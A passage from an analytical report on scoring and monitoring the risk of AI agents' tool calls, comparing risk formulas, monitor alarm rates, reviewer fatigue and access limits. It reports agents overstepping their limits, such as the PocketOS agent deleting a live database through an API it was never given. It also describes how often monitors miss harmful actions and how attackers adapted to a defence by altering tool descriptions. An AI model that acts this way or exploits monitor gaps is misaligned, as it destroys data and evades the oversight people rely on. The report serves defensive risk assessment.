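| What the tool does | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 | Query to a data warehouse |
| Reads from an external API | 1.0 | Market data feed |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 | Write to a staging database |
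| Makes irreversible changes | 5.0 | Wire transfer |

They add up the weights of all the agent's registered tools and cap the total, *T*, at 20. The agent's risk score is then

*R* = 0.6 × *I* × *A* + 0.4 × *T*

Here *I* is the greatest harm a wrong output could cause, scored from 1 to 10, and *A* is the agent's freedom from human oversight, scored from 1 to 5. The head of the business line assigns *I*, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in the top of three tiers, and those that score below 15.2 are in the lowest.

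The cap prevents a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One simulated agent only reads documents but has 60 tools, which give it a raw total of 30. With the cap, it scores 9.2 and stays in the lowest tier.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also claim to prove that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, which isn't quite true. An agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3 scores 14.6 with ten internal read-only tools, which puts it in the lowest tier. With twenty such tools, it scores 16.6 and moves up to the middle tier. They show only that tools contribute at most 8 points, which is too few to lift an agent out of the lowest tier if the rest of its score is near zero.

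The weights represent damage. An irreversible change counts ten times as much as an internal read, but the factor of ten doesn't come from recorded losses. Only the autonomy score has much to do with likelihood, since people who review fewer actions catch fewer mistakes. The scheme also depends on a complete list of registered tools, but the PocketOS agent used an API that nobody had given it.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeToolBench*, have a language model do the scoring. The model gives each API 0 to 3 points for the sensitivity of its inputs, 0 to 3 for the type of operation (from reading to irreversible changes), and 0 to 3 for how widely a failure could spread. It does this in advance and stores the totals. Before an agent acts, the model also scores the user's instruction and the particular calls the agent has planned:

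*S* = *U* + max(*T* + *C*)

*U* is the score for the instruction, including its urgency and how often it repeats a tool. *T* is the API's stored score, and *C* is the score for the call with its actual values. The maximum is over all calls in the plan, so one dangerous call makes the whole plan risky. If *S* is above 10, the agent needs approval.

One example is an instruction to transfer 100 yuan to the same person 100 times. Each transfer looks ordinary, but the repetition adds up to three points. Most of the scoring is about damage, although a harmful or oddly urgent instruction may also make an attack more likely.

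### Scores for flaws in an agent

OWASP publishes a scoring system for agentic AI called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. It starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to score software flaws from 0 to 10, and adds points for what the agent can do:

AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × (*F* / 10) × *E*) × *M*

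*B* is the flaw's CVSS score, and *F* is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, memory and tools, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *E* is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* ranges from 1 for weak protections to 0.67 for strong ones.

An agent scores 0 for tools if it has no tools or only read-only ones, 0.5 if it can also write within tight limits, and 1 if it has broad, powerful tools. Full access to a database and full control of a company's cloud servers both score 1, so this factor doesn't distinguish between them.

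The choice of tools also has little effect on the score. Suppose a demonstrated flaw has a CVSS score of 5, the agent's other nine factors add up to 5, and protections are weak. The final score is 7.4 with read-only tools and 7.9 with the most powerful ones, both in the "high" band. If the flaw's CVSS score is 9, the same change in tools adds less than 0.1. In this formula, agents' abilities add less the more severe the flaw is, although OWASP describes them as a "force multiplier".

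Protections affect the score much more, and strong ones lower even a flaw with the maximum score to 6.7, which is "medium". OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional and plans to calibrate it with data from real deployments. It also warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because a step from 5 to 6 need not mean the same increase in harm as a step from 9 to 10. The warning is sensible, but the formula adds up ten ratings whose steps need not be equal either.

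AIVSS covers damage and, in a limited sense, likelihood. CVSS accounts for how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw, and *E* records whether anyone has done so, but a flaw that attackers used once gets the same *E* as one they use every day. Accidents are harder to score. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an agent takes "clear cache" to mean deleting the root directory, and someone would have to treat that misunderstanding as a software flaw to score it.

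### Likelihood by judgement

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, developed at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The framework scores risks by capability instead of by individual tool, because new tools appear too quickly to write rules for each one and a single tool can allow many actions. For example, one connection to GitHub may let an agent both read proposed changes and commit code. The capabilities in the framework include code execution, internet access, file and data management, and the use of APIs, and they resemble the four tool types.

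Each organisation rates every risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets its own thresholds for which risks it must address. Khoo and colleagues rate risks for two hypothetical systems. For a research assistant that reads the web, they rate prompt injection from malicious sites 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. For a coding agent, they rate the deletion of files or database tables 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, because the agent can only access a staging environment.

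The 5 is based on real attacks having occurred and needing no special access. The 4 is based on the Replit deletion, even though Khoo and colleagues call such failures relatively rare. Both ratings depend on whether something has happened rather than how often, so a rate of one deletion per thousand tasks could receive the same 4 as a rate of one per billion.

The Delegation Risk Framework, whose incident calculation understated average damage, does give numerical probabilities. One of its pages, *Probability Priors*, lists default failure rates for four kinds of component:

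| Component | Accidents | Deliberate misbehaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 0.01% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Narrow machine-learning model | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| General language model | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Agent | 20% | 14% | 34% |

These rates cover only likelihood, and they don't vary by tool. An agent that compares train fares and one that manages a bank's database both start at 34%. The rate for ordinary code is per use, but the page gives no unit for agents. If 20% were the accident rate per call, and calls failed independently, almost every session of 46 calls (about the average in the GitHub logs) would include an accident. The figure makes more sense as a rate per task, and even then most failures would presumably harm nobody.

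The page's adjustments can produce impossible results. Users multiply the accident rate by 2 for complex tasks and by 3 for healthcare, which gives an agent doing complex work in a hospital an accident rate of 120%. The healthcare multiplier also seems to reflect damage rather than likelihood. Mistakes may well be worse in a hospital, but that is no reason to expect three times as many of them. The page describes most of its estimates as "extrapolations, not measurements".

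### Four calls under three schemes

Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, scores individual calls. The paper, from October, describes a system in which a small language model on the user's device proposes each action and passes the difficult ones to a larger model. Part of that decision depends on four risk tiers:

- R0: the call only reads, such as a calendar search.
- R1: it makes a minor, reversible change, such as drafting an email without sending it.
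- R2: its effects are visible to outsiders or involve money or privacy, such as sending the email to somebody outside the company.
- R3: it is destructive or hard to reverse, such as permanently deleting a file.

The tier depends on both the tool and its arguments, the inputs the agent supplies. A narrow lookup is R0, but a bulk export through the same tool could be R2 or R3.

The table below applies three of the schemes to four calls. The SafeToolBench numbers are the API's stored scores for inputs, operation and reach, in that order.

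| Call | Narayanan and Nagaraj, weight | Xia and colleagues, API score | Younesi, tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query an internal database for every customer's name and home address | 0.5 | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 | R2 |
| Delete 10,000 customer records that have no backup | 5.0 | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 | R3 |
| Fetch a public web page | 1.0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | R0 |
| List the files in a folder, using a shell with full access to a shared server | 5.0 | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 | R0 |

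Another assessor might change a few of these scores by a point, but the largest disagreements between the schemes would remain. The folder listing ties for first place in the two schemes that score tools, because the shell that runs it could also delete everything on the server. It ties for last in Younesi's scheme, because this particular command changes nothing. The customer query ranks below the page fetch under the four weights and above it in the other two schemes.

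Adding the rest of the SafeToolBench formula doesn't solve the problem with the shell. The folder listing gains one point, because even an instruction with no deadline scores 1 for urgency, for a total of 9. The customer query gains three, for a total of 7. A harmless use of a powerful tool can't score less than the tool itself, because the instruction and the arguments can only add points.

Khoo and colleagues' examples suggest yet another order. They rate web access above database deletion for both impact and likelihood, although the ratings are for different systems and the deletion could affect only a staging environment. Web access scores higher partly because of prompt injection, which a scheme will miss if it is based only on what fetching a page changes.

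### Whether risk belongs to the tool or the call

People who score individual calls think that the tool type leaves out most of what matters, because the same database tool may be able to look up one price or erase every order. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, supports this view with three factors, none of which is a tool type:

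- Stakes are how serious a failure could be. Scheduling is low-stakes, and work that affects somebody's health is high-stakes.
- Reversibility is how easily somebody could undo the action. Deleting data and sending messages count as irreversible, while work in a test environment counts as reversible.
- Affordances are what the agent's design allows, such as remembering earlier sessions or choosing and combining tools for itself.

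The first two factors can differ between calls to the same tool. The third describes the agent and covers cases like prompt injection, where the harm may come several calls later.

However, a company has to decide whether to give an agent a shell before the agent has written any commands. At that point the company knows the type of tool but not the arguments the agent will use. Coarse classes also take less work, because somebody can classify a tool once, while a scheme for calls needs a rule or a model to check every call as the agent works. Xia and colleagues store their API scores in advance partly to save this work. Finer classes would also divide the few recorded incidents among more classes.

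A tool call's arguments don't always reveal the danger either. At PocketOS, the request showed that the agent was about to delete a storage volume, but not that the volume held the live database and its backups. A cautious scheme would still have put that call in the top tier. But it would probably have put opening a damaged database in the lowest tier, even though that was one of the harmful diagnostic steps in InfraBench.

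The two approaches are compatible, because the incident rate for a tool type is an average over its calls. Suppose that 99% of shell commands are in the lowest tier, with 0.02 incidents per million, and that 1% are in the highest, with 10 per million. (These numbers are invented.) The average is

0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 0.12 per million

This is the rate for code execution in the earlier example, but it doesn't match the rate for either group of commands. If 5% of a company's commands were in the highest tier, the average would be about 0.52 per million, more than four times as high, even with the same shell and agent. A rate by tool type is therefore useful for deciding whether to give an agent access to a tool if the company uses the tool in a typical way. Once the agent is running, the tier of each call is much more informative.

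### Testing the scores against incidents

If the four severity weights are meant to be proportional to expected loss, irreversible changes should cost ten times as much per call as internal reads. To test this, a company could score its agents' calls before it knew the outcomes, then divide the total confirmed losses in each class by the number of calls in that class. If a million internal reads cost $600 on average and a million irreversible changes cost $60,000, the weights would put the two classes in the right order but understate the difference by a factor of ten.

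Probably only a large developer would have enough incidents to run this test on ordinary use. An easier first step is to check whether two assessors give the same score. Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak quite different scores, even though both used CVSS, an established scheme.

None of the six publications reports a test of its scores against recorded incidents.

| Scheme | What the scores express | Evidence offered |
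|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Damage, with some likelihood through autonomy | A simulation of 17 agents |
| Xia and colleagues | Mostly damage | 1,200 risky instructions written by GPT-4o |
| OWASP | Damage and ease of attack | A survey of contributors |
| Khoo and colleagues | Damage and likelihood | Two hypothetical systems |
| *Probability Priors* | Likelihood of failure | Extrapolation |
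| Younesi | Damage | 52 single-step tasks and 100 longer ones |

The simulation by Narayanan and Nagaraj forces one agent to fail and tracks which other agents depend on it. This tests how their system contains a failure, but not whether the tool weights are right.

SafeToolBench comes closer to testing tool scores. With GPT-4o as the judge, the full method flagged 83.0% of the risky instructions involving several apps and 80.7% of those involving one. Without the API scores, and with the threshold lowered to 8 to compensate, the figures fell to 72.4% and 61.7%. The API scores therefore seem to help the model recognise risky requests. But all 1,200 instructions were risky, so a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%. GPT-4o also wrote the instructions and helped select them, which may have made them easier for it to recognise.

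Younesi tested whether the risk tiers help the system decide when to use the larger model. The system completed 82.7% of the single-step tasks both with and without the tiers when it passed the same share of steps to the larger model. Wrong actions in the upper tiers numbered two out of 52 with the risk information and three without it, a difference Younesi treats as inconclusive. Even a larger difference would not have shown that calls in the upper tiers cause more harm in real use.

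In OWASP's December 2025 survey, respondents ranked ten risks. They put access control violations first and tool misuse in the upper middle, although OWASP's own list, supposedly in order of severity, begins with tool misuse. OWASP describes the survey as external validation, but the respondents were contributors to the project. The average scores for the ten risks covered only 31% of the possible range. OWASP takes this as a sign that the risks are closely connected, but it could also mean that the respondents disagreed with one another or had little basis for ranking the risks.

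Researchers could partly test the scores against public records by scoring the call behind each known incident. This would show how many incidents had a high score, but not how many harmless calls did. If 90% of both incidents and ordinary calls scored high, the scores would be useless as a warning. The test would also be partly circular for the Singapore framework, because Khoo and colleagues recommend using real cases to decide which risks to list and already use the Replit deletion to set a likelihood.

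## How an assumed base rate changes verification and monitoring

Whether a company relies on expert scores, recorded incidents or a guess, it must assume a probability that a tool call will do harm. This base rate affects which calls the company verifies before they take effect and how it responds to alarms from its monitoring. A tenfold error in the base rate can reverse these decisions, and the public evidence on tools is often uncertain by more than that.

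### When a call is worth checking

Checking a call is worthwhile if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the call would do harm, *e* is the share of that harm the check prevents, *L* is the loss if the harm happens, and *C* is the cost of the check. The threshold for *p* is therefore *C* / (*e* × *L*).

Suppose a check takes two minutes of an employee's time and costs $2, a harmful call loses the company $10,000, and the check prevents 80% of that harm on average. The check is worth its cost if the base rate of harmful calls is above 2 / (0.8 × 10,000) = 0.025%, or one in 4,000. If the company assumes a base rate of 0.01%, it would expect each check to save only 80 cents on average, which is less than the check costs, but at 0.1% the expected saving is $8 and the check is worthwhile.

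A company that considers these two rates equally likely should check every call, because their average, 0.055%, is above the threshold.

Actual rates per call may be far lower. In the earlier invented example, code execution had 0.12 incidents per million calls and an average loss of $50,000. An 80% effective check would save about half a cent per call, which might cover the cost of a software check but not a human one. Even for the riskiest 1% of shell commands, with 10 incidents per million, a check would save only 40 cents per command.

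### How many alarms are real

A monitor raises an alarm when a call looks harmful. The share of its alarms that are real is

*R* = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *d* is the detection rate, the share of harmful calls that set off an alarm, and *f* is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless calls that do. This table shows the results for a million calls when *d* is 90% and *f* is 2%.

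| Base rate | Harmful calls | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 19,998 | 0.45% |

The total number of alarms is almost the same in the last two rows, so a company can't work out the base rate by counting alarms and has to investigate them.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues that when break-ins on computer networks are rare, software that looks for them needs a very low false alarm rate for most of its alarms to be real. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers log 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the software detected every intrusion and raised a false alarm for one in 100,000 harmless events, 66% of its alarms would be real. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless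 events, only about 2% would be real. The detection rate mattered much less. At the lower false alarm rate, detecting 70% of intrusions instead of all of them reduced the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate was an assumption and called for measurements.

Based on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, he also expected people to ignore a system if half of its alarms were false. On cost alone, though, people should often keep checking the alarms. At a base rate of 0.01%, only 0.45% of alarms in the table are real, but a $2 review of each alarm would still save about $36 on average. Reviewing every call at that base rate would lose money, so the monitor makes human review affordable. At a base rate of 1%, even calls without an alarm would be worth checking, since about 0.1% of them would be harmful.

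Reviewing alarms saves little if harmful calls are rare enough. At 0.12 harmful calls per million, about one alarm in 185,000 would be real, so reviewing an alarm would save only 22 cents on average, even if each harmful call caused a $50,000 loss.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Waiting may be harder to justify with agents, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

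### Monitors for agents at low base rates

Tests of monitors for agents usually contain far more attacks than real use would. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None varied that share.

*StepShield* (2026) reports that 60% of alarms from a language-model monitor are real "even at realistic base rates", but the base rate it uses, 8.1%, is the share of misbehaviour in its own test set. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 8%, an estimate of how often users make malicious requests, and acknowledges that this is only a proxy for how often models misbehave.

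The next table applies the formula to published detection and false alarm rates. Anthropic's auto mode, the classifier that replaces manual approval in Claude Code, appears twice because it has two stages, a fast filter and a slower check of whatever the filter flags.

| Monitor | Detection | False alarms | Real alarms at 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, fast filter only | 93.4% | 8.5% | 10% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
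| Auto mode, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 68% | 17% | 2.0% |
| *StepShield*, language model | 95.4% | 5.6% | 15% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, simple classifier | 77.1% | 19.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.04% |

The monitors can't be ranked from these rows, because they were tested differently and some classify single actions, as auto mode does, while others classify whole sessions, as in Abbasi and colleagues. But the two auto mode rows do illustrate Axelsson's point. The second stage misses more harmful actions, yet at a base rate of 0.1% it raises the share of alarms that are real from 1.1% to 17%.

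The 83% detection rate comes from only 52 real cases, which Anthropic found because an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, so the actual rate may be lower. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. These scenarios were presumably harder than ordinary work, but the gap is a reason not to assume that the monitor will catch 83% of harmful actions in every setting.

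False alarm rates also depend on what the harmless work looks like. At a 2% attack rate, 7.6% of the simple classifier's alarms were real. That share rose to 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and fell to 3.9% when all were chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. A tool that people often use in unusual but legitimate ways could therefore produce many more false alarms than one with the same incident rate that people use in ordinary ways.

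A monitor's flag rate also depends on whether it is measured per call or per episode (a complete run of an agent). In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a monitor set to flag about 5% of calls raised at least one flag in 59% of episodes. That might be acceptable if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but a company that stopped the agent at every flag would interrupt most episodes.

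### High accuracy on mostly low-risk calls

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor when most calls are low-risk. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), of the bank Barclays, trained a "tool-risk probe", a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity just before a tool call to predict whether the call will be low, medium or high risk. These are its results for the model GPT-OSS 20B.

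| Actual level | Calls | Predicted low | Predicted medium | Predicted high | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 876 | 818 | 40 | 18 | 93% |
| Medium | 42 | 16 | 24 | 2 | 57% |
| High | 69 | 17 | 3 | 49 | 71% |

The probe was right about 90.3% of the calls, but a program that labelled every call "low" would be right about 88.8% and catch no high-risk calls. The probe missed 20 of the 69 high-risk calls and labelled 17 of those 20 low risk.

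Macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each risk level equal weight, shows more of this weakness. The counts above give a macro-F1 of 0.70, although the paper's main table lists 0.64.

In this test, 49 of the 69 calls the probe labelled high-risk (71%) were high-risk, and high-risk calls made up 7% of the sample. If they made up 0.1% of calls and the probe's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, only about 3% of its high-risk warnings would be correct.

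"Actual level" also needs some caution, because Tatsat and Shater assigned the levels using groups of keywords for different kinds of tool. A tool that runs shell commands therefore counts as high-risk whatever the command does. They tested whether the probe could predict these labels, not whether the calls harmed anybody. When they tried the probe on a different set of tools without retraining, it agreed with the expected level only 46.6% of the time. In one stock-trading example, it rated all five calls high-risk, including a request to look up account information.

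A simpler probe that read the model's activity directly was more accurate on the original data, at 94.0%, but it still missed 19 of 83 high-risk calls. Tatsat and Shater prefer the less accurate probe because people can inspect the features behind its warnings.

### How much human reviewers catch

The threshold of 0.025% assumed that a check prevents 80% of harm. People who approve commands all day may prevent much less.

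In an August 2026 study reported by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers doing coding work each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission prompt. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testing whether users notice a planted harmful command gives better evidence of approval fatigue than the often-quoted approval rate. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but if 99.9% of commands are harmless, even a very careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

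The study still has weaknesses. Anthropic used it to support making auto mode the default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The drop from 17% to 5% may also be partly because people who approve without reading get through prompts faster, and so were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Using the study's figures in place of 80% changes the verification decision.

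| Share of harm the check prevents | Threshold for a $2 check and a $10,000 loss | Average saving per check at a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.025% | $8.00 |
| 17% | 0.12% | $1.70 |
| 13.6% | 0.15% | $1.36 |
| 5% | 0.4% | $0.50 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the check no longer saves as much as it costs at any detection rate in the study. Even a company that estimates the base rate correctly could waste money on the check if it overestimates its reviewers' detection rate.

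Sending fewer calls to reviewers for approval may prevent more harm. Suppose reviewers catch 5% of dangerous calls when they review every call, and 17% of the dangerous calls they see when they review only the riskiest ones. The second policy prevents more harm if the calls it selects include more than about 30% of the dangerous ones.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats human attention as a limited budget, and every request for approval uses part of it. His results on fatigue come from a model, not from observing people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting the number of reviews per person for each level of risk, and planting known failures among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch. A company could use that measurement to replace the assumed 80% with its own figure.

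### Dividing a fixed review budget

A company with a fixed review budget should review the calls with the highest *p* × *e* × *L* per dollar of review cost. It doesn't need absolute incident rates to rank them, because an error that multiplies every tool's rate by the same factor won't change the order. Severity weights could replace *L* if they were proportional to losses.

The riskiest tool isn't always the best one to review. A reviewer can recognise a command that deletes a database, but may have no way to tell that a price on a web page is out of date. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes this argument about language models' answers in general. In its tests, ranking answers by how much a review would help was almost tied with ranking them by risk on one measure and did better on another. That advantage depends on the paper's assumptions about which kinds of errors a reviewer can fix.

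Ranking tool types wrongly by risk can cause large losses. Suppose a company can review 1,000 calls a month across two tool types, database queries and shell commands. One type has a harm rate of 0.1% and the other 0.02%, and each harmful call costs $10,000. If reviews prevent 80% of the harm in the calls they cover, reviewing only the riskier type saves $8,000 a month, and reviewing only the safer type saves $1,600. Choosing the wrong type therefore loses the company $6,400 a month in avoidable harm. Splitting the reviews equally saves $4,800 a month, whichever type is riskier.

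The same example shows when better data is worth buying. A company that has no idea which type is riskier can expect to save $4,800 a month, however it divides its reviews. A study that correctly identified the riskier type would raise the expected savings to $8,000, so it would be worth up to $3,200 a month. A study with an 80% chance of being right would be worth up to $1,920 a month.

If the company is already 90% sure that database queries are riskier, a perfect study is worth only $640 a month. The 80% study is worth nothing, because data has value only if some possible result would change the decision. Even if that study pointed to shell commands, the company should still think it about 69% likely that database queries are riskier, and would go on reviewing them.

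Companies can also use each review result to help decide what to review next. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) studies this approach for dividing human labels among tasks when nobody knows in advance where the software's predictions are least reliable. In simulations, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than an equal division, but in a real survey with 68 tasks it needed only 4.5% fewer.

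The gains can be much larger in testing before release. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, found that 50 test runs aimed at risky scenarios uncovered 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfectly informed tester could have found. Spreading the runs evenly uncovered 25%. The advantage shrank as the number of runs increased.

### Limits based on normal activity

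Some access controls avoid estimating incident rates by looking for departures from normal behaviour. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, describe one such system, developed at Perplexity and Purdue University mainly to defend against prompt injection. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the user's request, assigns it to a category of similar tasks, and extracts explicit limits, such as an email recipient or a maximum payment.
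2. The system adds a list of tools that agents normally use for that category. It also adds limits on the number of calls, the number of calls that change something or contact a third party, and the number of tokens.
3. Ordinary software checks each proposed call. It blocks calls that break an explicit limit or use a tool that isn't on the list.
4. If a call would take the agent over one of the activity limits, the software holds it and asks the agent to reconsider, then raises that limit by half.

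Each activity limit is the 95th percentile of past harmless runs, so about 5% of harmless runs would exceed a given limit, and between 5% and 15% would exceed at least one of the three. If attacks were rare, nearly all of the resulting warnings would be false, but a false warning does little harm because the agent can continue after reconsidering.

On DTap, the hardest of four sets of tests, RATION reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%. When there was no attack, agents completed 80.4% of tasks with RATION and 80.7% with no defence. In one part of DTap, attackers who adapted to RATION raised their success rate from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%, mostly by altering tool descriptions. Restoring the original descriptions brought the rate down to about 1%.

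The activity limits helped less than the system's emphasis on accumulated risk would lead one to expect. In that same part of DTap, explicit limits and the tool list had already reduced the rate of successful attacks from 42.3% to 6.4%, and adding the activity limits did not lower it further. On another set, AgentDyn, adding them lowered the rate from 5.9% to 1.4%.

These limits count activity rather than expected damage. The PocketOS agent destroyed a database with a single request, which would have added one call to the total. The past runs also have to be harmless, because if an agent routinely leaked data and nobody noticed, Du and colleagues' method would treat the leaks as normal.

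### How monitoring distorts the record

Companies tend to find more problems where they look harder. Suppose a company's agents make equal numbers of database and browsing calls, and 100 of each are harmful in a year. After the calls have run, the company reviews half of the database calls and a twentieth of the browsing calls. It learns only about the harm its reviewers find, so it records 50 database incidents and 5 browsing incidents.

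Suppose a team reviews ten times as many database calls as calls to another, equally risky tool, and so records ten times as many database incidents. If it divides next year's reviews in proportion to these incidents, database calls will again get ten times as many reviews and produce ten times as many recorded incidents. Every year, the record will seem to justify monitoring database calls more closely, although they are no riskier.

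Closer monitoring can also make a tool look less risky than it is. If reviewers stop harmful calls before they run, and the company records only actual harm, it will record 50 database incidents and 95 browsing incidents, assuming somebody notices them all. Database access will look about half as risky as browsing because reviewers watched it more closely. To compare the tools, the company has to record blocked calls separately from harm and keep track of how closely it watched each tool.

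New tools may also seem more dangerous than they are for a different reason. Abbasi and colleagues simulated new tools by hiding the names of familiar ones from their detectors. One detector's false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Training it with some of the tool names hidden kept the rate at 7% or below. Without such training, a company that counted alarms could wrongly conclude that its newest tool was its most dangerous.

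Random audits help with all of these problems. The company selects some calls at random from every tool type, regardless of alarms, and investigates whether they did harm or would have done so if nobody had stopped them. The investigators shouldn't know which calls set off an alarm. The company can audit some types more heavily, provided it records each call's chance of selection and weights the results to match, so that a harmful call found in a 1-in-10 sample counts as ten.

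Audits need large samples when harm is rare. If a company audits 3,000 database calls and finds three harmful ones, its estimate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.02% to 0.29%. This range includes the 0.025% threshold, so the company can't be quite sure that checking every call is worthwhile. At $2 each, the audits would cost $6,000, though a proper investigation would probably cost more than a quick check.

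Harm at a few incidents per million calls is too rare for such audits to measure, but they could still measure more common problems, such as agents using a more powerful tool than the task requires.

### Decisions that don't depend on the rate

Some precautions are worthwhile at nearly any plausible base rate, because they are cheap or limit the damage. For example, if a $2 check prevents 80% of harm, reducing the possible loss from $10,000 to $100 raises the threshold from 0.025% to 2.5%, where the threshold is the base rate above which the check is worth its cost. The company then has no reason to check each call at a base rate of 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%.

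Isolated backups limit the loss when an agent deletes data. If a company's agents make 100,000 database calls a month, and backups they can't reach cost $200 a month and prevent 80% of the $10,000 loss from a harmful call, the backups pay for themselves at any rate above 0.25 harmful calls per million. PocketOS might have avoided most of its disruption if it had kept recent backups outside the volume that its agent deleted. Backups don't help when an agent leaks data, so companies need other limits for leaks.

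Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, describes several limits on what an agent can do. He is Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and some of his examples promote its products, but the measures would work with any company's agents:

- Remove the delete action from a tool if the agent doesn't need it.
- Keep passwords and access tokens outside the environment where the agent runs.
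- Allow outgoing traffic only to approved addresses, so that a hijacked agent has nowhere to send stolen data.
- Let an agent that reads untrusted content draft emails, but have a person send them.

A company can choose these measures by asking what the worst outcome would be, without estimating how likely it is. It should also base them on what the agent can reach, not on what it has done so far. After Anthropic upgraded the model behind an agent that helps with security incidents, the agent for the first time asked a second agent to write a fix for the software. A person still had to review the fix before it went live, so the existing limits covered the new behaviour.

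Removing one route to an action may leave another open. Clinton warns that an agent without a delete tool could still delete a live database through an engineer's browser or command line.

Restrictions can do more harm than they prevent if they stop agents from doing useful work. In Du and colleagues' tests on DTap, a defence that filtered the agent's tools before each task reduced successful attacks to 11.2%, lower than RATION did. But when there was no attack, agents with filtered tools completed only 29.0% of tasks, compared with 80.7% when they had all their tools. Removing a permission that the agent never uses doesn't interfere with its work, so a company can do that first.
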